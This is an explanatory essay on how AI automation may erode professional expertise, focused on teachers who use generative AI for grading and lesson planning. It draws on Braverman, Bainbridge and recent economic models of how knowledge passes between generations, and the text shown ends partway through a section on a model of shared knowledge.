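# How automation can erode professional expertise, and the case of teachers and graders who use AI

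## What deskilling means and how it could be detected

Deskilling is the loss of skill from a job or from the people who do it. The idea comes from the study of industrial work, where Harry Braverman popularized it in the 1970s, and it now comes up wherever professionals use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Among teachers, the worry is mainly about preparing lessons, grading student work and writing feedback. *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 37% of teachers in the OECD's 2024 survey already used generative AI for work. It also relays a concern, though not a finding, that extensive use for these tasks could erode teachers' professional skills.

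Suppose an English teacher used to spend most of a Sunday reading and scoring thirty essays. Now an AI system proposes the scores, and the teacher looks them over and approves them before lunch. Some classrooms are already close to this. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher describes AI grading as a kind of new teaching assistant that gives quick first-pass feedback, while the teacher still reviews the work and makes the final decision.

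The English teacher might lose only some tedious weekend grading, but might also lose the ability to spot a weak argument, a sense of what a good essay by a fifteen-year-old looks like, or the knowledge that a particular student has stopped trying. These losses would happen at different speeds, and detecting each would require different evidence.

### Four things that go by one name

A job can come to need less skill. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s its bakers judged by smell and sight when the bread was ready; by the 1990s their successors tapped icons on a screen. The bread was still good, but more kinds of people could do the work, and it paid less. No baker had to forget anything for this to happen, because different people now did the work. The economist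 David Autor (2024) tests how expert a job is by asking who could fill in for whom. Most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but not the reverse. By this test, grading would need less expertise if a school could let anyone who can use a computer approve the scores.

Skill decay, by contrast, happens inside a person. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, define skills as learned behaviours, backed by relevant knowledge, that people use to accomplish a task. Practice builds skills and then helps people retain them. If a teacher with fifteen years of grading experience spends two years approving AI scores and can then no longer reliably tell a B essay from a C, their skill has decayed, even if their job description hasn't changed.

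A first-year teacher has not yet developed this skill, and may never develop it if an AI scores every set of essays from the first week on. This is called never-skilling. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) suggest that never-skilling is harder to see than the decay of an existing skill, because nothing deteriorates. They also concede that there is no direct evidence of it among medical trainees yet. A novice's own record can't reveal it, so researchers have to compare novices who trained with AI to novices who trained without it.

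Finally, a person can learn mistakes from the machine, which the medical literature calls mis-skilling. If an AI overrates long sentences, a teacher who has seen a few thousand of its scores may start to overrate them too, even when grading without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that this can happen at any stage of a career. More practice may not correct the problem if the teacher is practising the wrong thing.

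### What a teacher has to lose

Expertise here means the ability to do a specific kind of task reliably well when most people without the training could not. For example, a maths teacher who sees a student write that 3/4 plus 1/2 makes 4/6 knows at once that the student added the numerators and added the denominators, and knows which explanation tends to fix the mistake.

Some of that expertise is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by practice or by working beside an expert. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) describes how doctors who have mastered disease categories stop consciously thinking about them, though the categories still shape what they notice. Similarly, an experienced teacher can often hear that a class has stopped following the lesson, and slows down, without being able to state the rule. Deskilling is a particular concern for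 tacit knowledge because a school cannot preserve it in a manual and reteach it from there.

Judgement has a more exact definition in research on assessment. In Royce Sadler's account, which *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) draws on, a person who judges student work needs three things: an idea of how good the work ought to be, the ability to see how far it falls short, and some means of closing the gap. For example, a history teacher knows what a sound causal argument from a fifteen-year-old looks like, sees that an essay lists events without connecting them, and writes in the margin, "Why did that lead to the war?" A teacher who approves a proposed score at a glance may do none of this.

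Relational engagement is the attention, knowledge of individual students and mutual trust that arise when teachers deal directly with students and their work. For example, a teacher notices an odd paragraph about a father who left in a student's essay on *Macbeth*, and asks the student the next day how things are at home. Many of the teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) feared that relying too much on AI-generated content would make their teaching impersonal and detached from students' needs. Unlike a skill, which decays over years, this engagement is lost as soon as a teacher approves scores without reading the essays.

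### The argument in five steps

The general case that automation erodes expertise runs as follows.

1. An AI system does part of a professional's work faster, and well enough to use.
2. The professional therefore practises that part less.
3. With less practice, unaided performance falls. Unaided performance is how well the person does the task when the AI is absent.
4. People whose skill has weakened catch fewer of the machine's errors.
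5. The loss stays hidden for as long as the machine works.

The first four steps are empirical, and so is most of the fifth. Any of them could turn out false.

A trial could test whether AI makes the work faster by timing teachers with and without it, including the minutes they spend checking and correcting its output. If the trial found no time saved, it would refute the first step.

The second step, that saved time means lost practice, is less obvious. Cash and colleagues point out that a student with a maths problem can let the AI submit the answer, have it review their solution, or ask only for a hint about the approach, and that these probably affect the mind differently. Likewise, a teacher who scores every essay and only then looks at the AI's score practises as much as before. Records of how teachers actually work could therefore refute this step. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes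 estimating, for each step a person did with AI, the sequence of steps they would have needed without it, then calculating the fraction saved. People with higher scores tended to understand the task less well. That correlation alone does not show whether handing over the work weakened their understanding or whether those who understood less handed over more.

The fall in unaided performance has the best theoretical support. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that skills decline with disuse, and that skill at mentally demanding tasks declines more than skill at mainly physical ones. Grading essays is almost all mental effort, so teachers who delegate it should expect to get worse at it. This prediction needs to be tested, and it fails if teachers who have delegated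 grading for years can grade as well without AI as comparable teachers who never delegated it. The theory doesn't predict a general mental decline, and these teachers would probably get worse at little besides grading. Cash and colleagues think that basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention may well not erode, because even deliberate training barely changes them.

The fourth step, from weaker skill to missed errors, is easier to doubt. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks at work, describes the usual chain, in which skills narrow and the narrower skills limit a worker's ability to detect errors in the system. But checking might be a separate skill, and reviewers get plenty of practice at it. Appiah cites a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time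 assessing it. Perhaps a teacher who reviews thousands of proposed scores becomes very good at spotting the bad ones. Researchers could test this by planting errors among the AI's scores. If teachers whose unaided grading had slipped caught as many as teachers whose grading had not, the fourth step would be wrong. Appiah doubts that checking can be separated from the ability to do the work, since collaboration with a machine "presupposes competence."

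The loss stays hidden partly because, if the AI supplies the score, the quality of the score carries no information about the teacher's skill. Whether the teacher notices the loss anyway is an empirical question, and Macnamara and colleagues suspect not. A surgeon who stops operating knows that the skill is getting rusty, but one who operates with an AI assistant keeps having successful operations and gets no such warning. Tsim and colleagues call the decay of an existing skill the most visible kind of skill failure, because it shows up in performance assessments. Both views can be right if the assessments are done without the AI. The fifth step would fail if teachers could accurately estimate how well they grade unaided, or if schools could spot the decline in ordinary work. If it holds, the lost skill becomes a problem when the machine fails, as the industrial psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge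 warned long before generative AI.

### Bad output, over-trust and lost skill

People often confuse three findings: better results with AI, over-trust in AI, and worse performance once the AI is removed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel of experts has settled the right score for each of the thirty essays. The teacher gets 24 right alone. The AI gets 27 right and the teacher approves all its scores, so the results improve by three essays. But two of the AI's three mistakes are on essays that the teacher had scored correctly alone. Accepting those two mistakes is over-trust, or automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Two years later, the school switches the AI off and the teacher gets 21 of thirty comparable essays right. Of the three findings, only this drop from 24 to 21 in the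 teacher's unaided score bears on lost skill.

Automation can also make output worse. Macnamara and colleagues report that, at least under heavy workload, automated aids start to hurt performance when their accuracy falls below roughly 70%, and that some people kept relying on aids so poor that they would have done better alone. Such results are a reason to change the tool or how people use it, but they are not evidence that anyone's ability has declined. Neither is automation bias, since Macnamara and colleagues note that it disappears when people work without the automation.

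Research papers do not always distinguish automation bias from mis-skilling. *Beyond Time Saved* describes a study of prescribing in which clinicians dropped correct initial judgements in about 5% of cases after wrong automated advice, and treats this as automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* counts the same sort of behaviour as evidence of mis-skilling. Automation bias is the better reading, because a doctor who had the right answer before seeing the advice had not lost the skill, and has learned a wrong habit only if the error returns when there is no advice. The same caution applies to an experiment that Tsim and colleagues offer as direct evidence of mis-skilling, in which misleading AI explanations pushed medical students' diagnostic accuracy below that of students who got no explanation.

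### How to look for lost skill

In a randomized trial, a random draw decides who works with AI and who works without it. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large for chance must come from the AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it is relevant to never-skilling but hardly at all to the decay of a skill someone has practised for years.

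A before-and-after comparison measures people's performance before they get the AI and again after they have used it for a while. It is often the only practical option, but the result also reflects anything else that changed in the meantime. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that critics of a well-known colonoscopy study objected that the patients differed between the two periods. Either design can test for lost skill if it ends with a period without the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a common version, which compares people's behaviour before they get the AI, while they use it and after researchers remove it.

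Surveys taken at a single point in time are even weaker evidence. In them, heavier users of AI tend to show poorer critical thinking. This does not establish a decline in skill, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) correctly notes, because nobody measured how well the heavy users thought before they started using AI.

Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If essay scores average 60 with an SD of 10, a gain of 5 points is an effect of 0.5 SD and would move an average student to about the 69th percentile. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and would move the same student only to about the 54th percentile.

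### When the loss would not matter

Even a well-documented loss of skill can be harmless, but only if the machine is reliable, the skill has no other use, and nobody needs it to check the machine. Adding up the points on a multiple-choice test meets all three conditions, so there is no good reason to make teachers do it by hand to stay in practice. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to maintain a skill if AI becomes near perfect at the task in all or nearly all circumstances. Tsim and colleagues relay the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole methods became widespread, and who never learned to operate without them and do not need to. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses AI to draft the boilerplate of grant proposals and does not mind if the skill of writing it fades.

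Essay grading is a harder case. Even if the AI's scores were excellent, the skill of spotting weak arguments in essays presumably also helps a teacher respond when a student says something half right in class and decide what to teach next. Someone also has to be able to check a score when a parent disputes it, though not every teacher needs the skill for that. Appiah points to the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic navigation by the stars out of fear that an enemy might jam GPS. A few sailors who can do it may be enough for a fleet, and a school district could likewise keep a few strong graders for appeals and spot checks. But those graders would not help a classroom teacher who hasn't read the students' essays respond to them in class or plan the next lesson.

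## Why sociologists and engineers expected automation to erode skill

Long before generative AI, sociologists argued that employers reorganise work so that it needs less skill, and engineers argued that people who supervise machines forget how to do the work themselves. Critics of ready-made lessons later applied the sociologists' argument to teachers. Others in education think the critics mistook drudgery for useful practice.

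### Braverman on planning and doing the work

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman describes the skilled machinist of the 1880s, who received a drawing and chose the metal, the cutting tool, the depth of the cut and the speed of the lathe. Those choices determined how good the part was and how long it took to make. An employer who wanted faster work therefore had to argue with people who knew the work better.

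The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out to change this at the Midvale Steel works. Starting in 1880, he spent 26 years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests of metal cutting, varying one of twelve factors at a time. He turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and machinists had to use those settings.

In Braverman's account, managers collect what workers know, turn it into rules and move the planning into a separate office. They then tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. He sees it as how modern management works in general, and he thinks employers want it because it makes labour cheaper and easier to control.

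Braverman explains the saving with a principle from the mathematician Charles Babbage. An employer who hires one person for a whole job has to pay for the skill that the hardest part needs, even while that person does the easiest part. Splitting up the job avoids this. In one slaughterhouse, work on the hide alone was split into nine positions at eight rates of pay. Taylor openly wanted machines run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would cost less. Splitting up the job also gives the employer more control, because workers who don't understand the whole process can't easily dispute its pace.

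Braverman blamed the loss of skill mainly on employers rather than machines. Adam Smith's pin factory divided pin-making among many workers before modern machinery existed, and today one machine turns coils of wire into pins ready for sale. Workers could take turns running, repairing and improving that machine, and end up knowing more than the old craftsmen did. Braverman thought they don't because employers gain from keeping the knowledge among a few people. By this reasoning, buying an AI grading system would not in itself take skill out of teaching, but a school district would do so if it then hired lower-paid people to approve the scores or forbade teachers to change them.

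### Did jobs lose skill?

Braverman argued that mechanization could raise the average skill that jobs required even if most workers lost skill, because a few engineers might learn much more while most machine operators learned less. He was responding to the common view that work had become more skilled as technology advanced. The economist Harry Jerome had predicted in the 1930s that mechanization would raise average skill, and Braverman admitted that forty years later hardly anyone disagreed.

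He also distrusted the census statistics on skill. In the 1930s a census official created a category for machine operators, later called semi-skilled, and applied it to earlier decades as well. As a result, truck drivers counted as more skilled than people who had driven teams of horses, although few people today could harness and manage a team. This is a good reason to doubt that the census figures showed rising skill, but it doesn't show that skill fell.

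In the 1980s, opinion among sociologists turned against Braverman. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised Braverman's theory, evidence and methods. Researchers who used independent measures of skill mostly found a modest average rise in skill and little sign of the split Braverman had described.

More recent British surveys also don't seem to show a general collapse of skill. *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports that 46% of workers in 2024 said they would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from 20% in 1986. Employers may simply have started asking for degrees the work doesn't need. The share of workers whose jobs took more than six months of training barely changed, from 32% to 33%, although it had reached 41% in 2006.

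The evidence fits Braverman's claim about control better than his claim about skill. The same survey asked employees how much say they had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues found that the share with significant say fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024. The trend doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that workers can lose control while skill requirements hold steady or rise.

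These averages don't show whether automation erodes teachers' skill, because one occupation can lose skill while most others gain it. A survey question about degrees also wouldn't detect the loss in a job that already requires a degree.

### Bainbridge on the people who watch machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) raised a similar worry without assuming anything about employers' motives. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, including the rare, abnormal cases. Operators used to prepare for these cases by running the plant on ordinary days, but now the computer runs it.

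Studies of such plants had compared how experienced and inexperienced operators changed the level of output. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with beginners it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Worse, the operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

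Knowledge fades as well as technique. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that operators build a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They also need to know the plant's current state, so operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A teacher who reads thirty essays on Sunday probably gets a similar feel for the class before Monday's lesson.

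Bainbridge also doubted that people could reliably check automated systems. Even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A school that makes teachers sign off on every AI score could have the same problem. It is also odd to install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then ask the person to judge whether its decisions are right.

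For a profession, the most worrying part of Bainbridge's paper is about the next generation. She reported some concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. Economists have since written formal models of how knowledge passes between generations of workers, and airline pilots are the best-known test of whether supervisors keep their own skills. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra (2025) argues that expert teachers quietly repair bad AI output, while novices often can't see that anything is wrong with it. If so, a trial of AI grading could go very well because the experienced teachers in it fix the AI's mistakes, and that advantage will be lost once they retire.

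The comparison with industrial plants has limits, because a teacher can set aside a disputed essay for a few days and ask a colleague for a second opinion. AI grading may also fail often enough to keep teachers in practice. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. A mediocre grading system might therefore preserve teachers' skill better than an excellent one, provided that teachers correct its mistakes.

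### Packaged lessons

Michael Apple, an education scholar at the University of Wisconsin, applied Braverman's argument to schools in the early 1980s. He wrote about packaged curricula, which came with goals, worksheets, tests, instructions for the teacher and often the answers to expect from students. The publisher did the planning and the teacher carried it out. Scripted lessons go further and supply the teacher's exact words. Apple expected teachers who relied on packaged curricula to lose the skill of planning their own, while gaining other skills, such as techniques for managing behaviour.

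Teachers with too much to do often welcomed the packages, so Apple did not think that administrators simply forced them on teachers. In 1990 he and Susan Jungck published a study of a ready-made computer-literacy unit, titled "You Don't Have to Be a Teacher to Teach This Unit". If the title was literally true, teaching the unit fails Autor's test of expertise, because almost anyone could have filled in for the teacher.

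Packages may leave more of the work in place than Apple feared. *Are you on slide 8 yet?*, a study of standardised curricula commissioned by the NEU, a teachers' union in England, suggests that packages may change teachers' workload without reducing it. Teachers who once researched and chose their materials now spend that time interpreting and adapting generic ones, and a teacher who seriously adapts a lesson to a class is still planning.

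Braverman's account fits scripted lessons better than it fits generative AI. A teacher who chooses to ask a chatbot for a lesson plan has not lost control to a manager, at least until the school responds by giving that teacher more classes. Bainbridge's argument applies whenever the teacher plans less, no matter who made that decision.

### What practice is supposed to teach

Rind (2025), in *Conceptualizing the Impact of AI on Teacher Knowledge and Expertise*, tries to explain which parts of a teacher's work build expertise, a question that neither Braverman nor Bainbridge answered. Rind uses cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a little in mind at once, so learning depends on what uses up that capacity. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, extraneous load is effort wasted on things like a confusing worksheet, and germane load is the effort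 that goes into building knowledge a person can use again. Rind applies the theory to teachers, though researchers usually apply it to students.

Suppose a student practising fractions in class on adaptive software adds the denominators. The software detects the error and offers an easier problem, which the student gets right. The student may well be better off, but the teacher never saw the mistake. Rind argues that teachers refine their explanations by seeing students struggle, and lose that chance when software responds first. World Education Blog (2026) quotes a teacher who no longer has to find students' gaps because a dashboard lists them: "The system shows me, and I just follow what it suggests."

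Rind thinks the risks depend on the tool. Adaptive software takes over decisions about what a student should do next. Dashboards can add to teachers' work, because teachers have to interpret predictions that come without explanations. Generative AI poses the greatest risk to germane load, the mental effort that goes into learning, if it supplies finished explanations and feedback, though a teacher who uses its drafts as raw material may learn from them.

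Rind offers no data for this theory and presents its claims as propositions for others to test. Researchers disagree about whether germane load is a separate kind of load, and Rind doesn't treat it as separately measurable. So a school can't use the theory to work out how much of a teacher's Sunday was useful practice and how much was drudgery.

Cognitive load theory also supports the opposing view. Its leading proponents have long argued that beginners learn badly when they have to work everything out for themselves, and often do better by studying worked examples. A good ready-made lesson is a worked example for a new teacher. *Examining the Impact of AI on Schema and Scaffolding in Educator Preparation* describes how trainees stop following a template step by step and come to remember the whole planning process as a single unit. They can then plan quickly for a new subject or age group.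 The disagreement is over whether trainees reach this point faster by writing plans or by studying good ones.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the idea of deskilling to morality. Like Aristotle, Vallor holds that people become fair, patient or honest through practice. They have to face situations that call for these qualities, act, and learn from what happens. If a machine handles those situations, people get less practice and may become worse at handling them. Vallor's cases include military robots and machines that care for people. Vallor also thinks that technology could help people build moral skill.

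Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good judgement can use AI responsibly even when they can't see how it works, partly because they notice morally important details that no rulebook lists. Their argument is mostly about soldiers. If they and Vallor are both right, using AI responsibly requires good judgement, which heavy use of AI could weaken.

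A teacher uses this kind of judgement when commenting on a bad essay by a student who has, for once, really tried. The teacher has to be honest without making the student give up. Vallor's claim seems plausible, but it would be very hard to test because there is no agreed way to score tact. Teachers also get many other chances to practise fairness and patience in a school day, so delegating some written comments to AI might make little difference.

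### Is it only busywork?

In *Deskilling Teachers Part 3* (2026), Andrew Old, an education blogger who has used ChatGPT to prepare lessons, defends making teachers' work easier. Old accepts that experience helps people learn to teach because it gives them feedback, but argues that discovery learning is a poor way to learn the job and that there is no reason to assume stress and long hours build skill.

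This is a strong argument because a well-tested lesson gives a new teacher something good to imitate. It also makes feedback easier to interpret, since fewer things are likely to be wrong at once. If a teacher writes a photosynthesis lesson at eleven at night and it fails the next day, they may not know whether the explanation, the worksheet or the lack of sleep was to blame.

Much of the paperwork around teaching has even less value. The Independent Teacher Workload Review Group's *Eliminating unnecessary workload around planning and teaching resources* (2016) distinguishes planning, which it treats as thinking, from the written daily plans that schools in England collected as evidence of good teaching. Some schools made teachers annotate a seating plan for every lesson and justify it. In a consultation on workload, 38% of respondents called detailed daily or weekly planning an unnecessary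 burden. Many schools kept preparing huge folders of plans for inspections even though inspectors had said they did not require them. Teachers lose nothing valuable if they use AI to fill these folders.

The group wanted every school to have shared, fully resourced plans for each term, and teachers to make more use of good textbooks. It thought new teachers would benefit because they could concentrate on teaching. John Blake, then head of education at the think tank Policy Exchange, likewise proposed that teachers take many more of their lessons from external resources, while keeping the right to write their own. Blake hoped this would make teaching a more attractive career, which also matters for expertise because teachers who burn out and quit in their third year don't become experts.

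Daniel Buck (2026), in *Why Teachers Shouldn't Offload Their Busywork to AI*, replies that the supposed busywork is the work of teaching. When Buck was an assistant principal, writing a few lines to a parent about a child's behaviour could take 15 minutes or a whole afternoon, mostly spent working out why the child was acting up, what had happened before and who else should be involved. As an English teacher, Buck found that writing even one question for the end of a lesson meant deciding what a good answer would look like, which then helped with follow-up questions in class. Buck also learned students' strengths and weaknesses by reading their work.

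In a comment published by No More Marking, an assessment company, a chemistry teacher explains that grading informed their lesson planning. They built animations for lessons around particular misconceptions they had learned about from assessing students' work. On this view, a teacher who delegates grading will also plan worse lessons, even if they still write every lesson themselves.

Another commenter's experience is harder to classify. This teacher scanned 28 handwritten scripts and spent two hours discussing the criteria and feedback with Claude, about as long as grading them by hand would have taken. Claude then pointed out that one student had improved a lot over the last two assignments, which the teacher hadn't noticed. Tired teachers can miss such things, though Buck might say that a teacher who had read every script closely would have noticed.

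Many teachers agree with Buck about planning. *Review of teacher workload management approaches* found that teachers considered lesson planning time-consuming but did not want to reduce or delegate it, because they saw it as integral to good teaching. This is evidence of what teachers value, but only weak evidence that they learn from planning, because skilled people often like using their skills whether or not anyone needs them to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

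Buck and the Review Group agree more than they appear to. The group calls planning essential, wants teachers to develop the shared plans together, and accepts that trainees should have to show their planning in ways that experienced teachers need not. They disagree about whether teachers who start from somebody else's lesson still do the thinking. Colleagues who write a lesson together have to discuss why it should work, but a teacher who gets one from a chatbot can skip that discussion.

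### What would decide it

A randomized trial could settle much of this. Researchers could assign some new teachers to write most of their own lessons for two years, some to teach from good shared lessons, and some to use AI-generated lessons. At the end, every teacher would plan a lesson on an unfamiliar topic without help. To test whether they know what students misunderstand, the teachers would also predict their students' wrong answers on a short quiz before the students took it. If Old is right, the teachers with shared lessons should do at least as well as those who wrote their own. If Buck is right, they should do worse, and the teachers with AI lessons probably worse still.

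A similar trial of grading could have half the teachers read all their students' essays and give the others AI scores with a summary of common errors. It would need to include both new and experienced teachers. Someone who has read thousands of essays may need only the words "lists events without connecting them" to know what went wrong, while a novice may not know what such an essay looks like. A trial with experienced teachers alone could miss the problem that Bainbridge described.

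The researchers should also record what teachers do with any time they save. A teacher who spends it talking to students about their essays might learn more about what they misunderstand than one who grades alone. The researchers should also count the teachers who leave, because if shared lessons keep more people in the job, a school could end up with more expertise even if each teacher learned a little less per year.

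## Economic models of how expertise is passed on

A two-year trial can measure what new teachers learn, but it is too short to show how a profession changes over several decades, as each generation of beginners goes on to train the next. Economists have started to build mathematical models of this process, though not with teachers in mind. The models' results follow from their assumptions, so those assumptions need checking against how schools hire and train people.

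### Which tasks the machine takes over

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. By 2018, average pay for accounting clerks had risen by 39% after inflation, while their number had fallen by 32%. For inventory clerks, pay fell by 13% and the number of jobs nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with the harder problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid more. In warehouses, software and scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, so pay fell even as the number of jobs grew.

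The model assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, as in Autor's comparison of air traffic controllers and crossing guards. It also assumes that each worker has to do every task in the job that machines haven't taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines whom an employer can hire. The employers Babbage described saved money by giving the easy parts of a job to lower-paid workers, but in this model the tasks can't be divided that way. Teaching seems closer to the model, since it would be awkward to have one person explain fractions and another answer the students' questions about them.

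To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to one field. Jobs that lost their easier tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while jobs that lost their harder tasks tended to do the reverse. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms need only so much accounting. Their measure also probably undervalues teachers, because a task like noticing when the class has stopped following can be described without rare words, even though most people can't do it reliably.

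*Beyond Job Displacement*, a shorter essay by Autor and Thompson (2026), adds that the same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. Similarly, scoring essays could be routine for an experienced teacher but the most demanding part of a teaching assistant's job. The same AI grader might then make the teacher's job more expert and the assistant's less so.

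AI that adds up test scores removes an easy task from teaching, while AI that plans lessons and judges essays removes hard ones. Many people still wouldn't be able to do the job, because it requires keeping thirty teenagers working for an hour. Teachers' pay would also change less than clerks' pay did, because public schools often use fixed pay scales and governments decide who may teach. A government short of teachers could relax those rules, though, and good AI lesson plans would make that easier to defend.

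The model takes people's skills as given. In the model, losing the easy tasks benefits whoever keeps the job, but beginners often do those tasks while they learn the hard ones.

### Paying for a mentor with work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people start as novices and later become experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. The skill is tacit, so nobody can learn it from a manual. Machines can do some, but not all, of the routine work, and each expert who runs a team needs more than one novice.

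Novices want to work for the best experts because a better mentor means higher earnings later. They accept lower pay to do so, but pay can't fall below zero, a limit called the zero lower bound on wages. Novices can't pay experts to train them, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against a skill that it can neither verify nor repossess. At the very best experts, pay reaches zero and more novices want to work for them than they have places for.

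In real life, novices more often work long hours in return for training than work for free. Ide mentions junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week, and the consulting firm McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of its applicants. As Ide concedes, such firms also reject people because they want the most able, so low acceptance rates are only weak evidence for the model.

Suppose there are six novices and three experts, and the experts have skill levels of 10, 6 and 4 (the numbers are invented). Each expert's team needs three novices, so the two best experts take all six. If novices reach the skill level of the expert they work under, the next generation will have an average skill of 8. Then a machine takes over a third of the novices' work, so each team needs only two. The expert with a skill level of 4, who had no team before, takes the two remaining novices, and the next generation's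 average falls to 6.67.

Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first because three teams are working instead of two, each with better machines. But 6.67 is also the average skill of the three experts, so the next generation will be no more skilled than this one, whereas before the machine it would have been.

In Ide's full model, this happens in every generation. Output grows each generation by a factor equal to the number of novices per expert, raised to a power between 0 and 1. The power is higher when outstanding experts are less rare. With Ide's illustrative values, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by about 68%, but growth falls from about 30% per generation to about 10%. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines, and the gap keeps widening. These figures are not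 forecasts, but they show how automation could raise output for a long time and still reduce it in the long run.

The zero lower bound stops novices from paying to prevent this. Suppose learning from the best expert is worth an extra $100,000 to a novice over a career, and replacing the novice with a machine saves the expert $20,000. Both would gain if the novice paid the expert $50,000 to keep the job. But the novice doesn't have $50,000 and already works for nothing, so the expert buys the machine. Ide shows that automation can therefore make society worse off, if people care enough about the future.

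An opposing effect arises because experts have limited time to supervise. If machines need less supervision than novices, a good expert can run more teams. In the example, the best expert might now run two teams of two. That expert would take four novices, the expert of skill 6 would take the other two, and the next generation would have an average skill of 8.67, higher than before the machine arrived. Ide calls this the scale effect. It is weak if the machines are barely better than novices, or if checking the novices' work takes up the expert's time.

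Automation can also be harmless in the model if no one learned anything from the tasks it removes. An expert with fewer novices might teach each of them better. Ide still thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of places with top experts better than it fits the scale effect.

The assumption that novices inherit exactly their mentor's skill is obviously too strong, but two studies, neither about automation, provide decent evidence that early colleagues matter. Ide cites one by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company, where younger software engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. In the other, by Oyer, economists who entered the job market in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting effects on their research.

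Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modelled one expert training one novice. As Ide describes it, the novice can quit once trained, so the expert passes on knowledge slowly and benefits from the novice's work in the meantime. If AI does that work, the expert gains less from training anyone. But if AI also makes expertise more valuable, the novice has more reason to stay until the training is complete, and the apprenticeship may survive.

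Ide's mechanism fits teaching badly. Trainee teachers don't usually compete for a mentor by offering to work for less. A university or other training provider places them in a school, and the mentor doesn't take them on mainly as cheap labour. If an AI system starts grading essays for the mentor, the provider doesn't send the trainee to a worse mentor as a result. Unlike the market in Ide's model, the provider can send trainees to the best mentors whether or not those mentors need help. Those mentors might also have more time to watch trainees teach, which would be a scale effect of sorts.

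Part of the worry may still apply to teaching. Some schools probably agree to host trainees because an extra adult is useful, and they might be less keen if AI did the planning and grading that trainees help with. More importantly, new teachers soon spend most of their day alone with a class, so they learn much more from their own practice than from working beside an expert. Ide deliberately leaves out lost practice to show that growth can slow even without it, but for teachers lost practice is probably the bigger problem.

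### When everyone else's effort is useful

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model of knowledge that a whole community shares. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. A history teacher similarly needs to know both how fifteen-year-olds tend to misunderstand causes and what a particular student got wrong in an essay.

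In the model, each person has to make one estimate about the general matter and one about the specific case. Each estimate counts as right if it comes close enough to the truth. In simplified notation:

expected payoff = *a* × P(general) + *b* × P(general) × P(specific) − cost of effort

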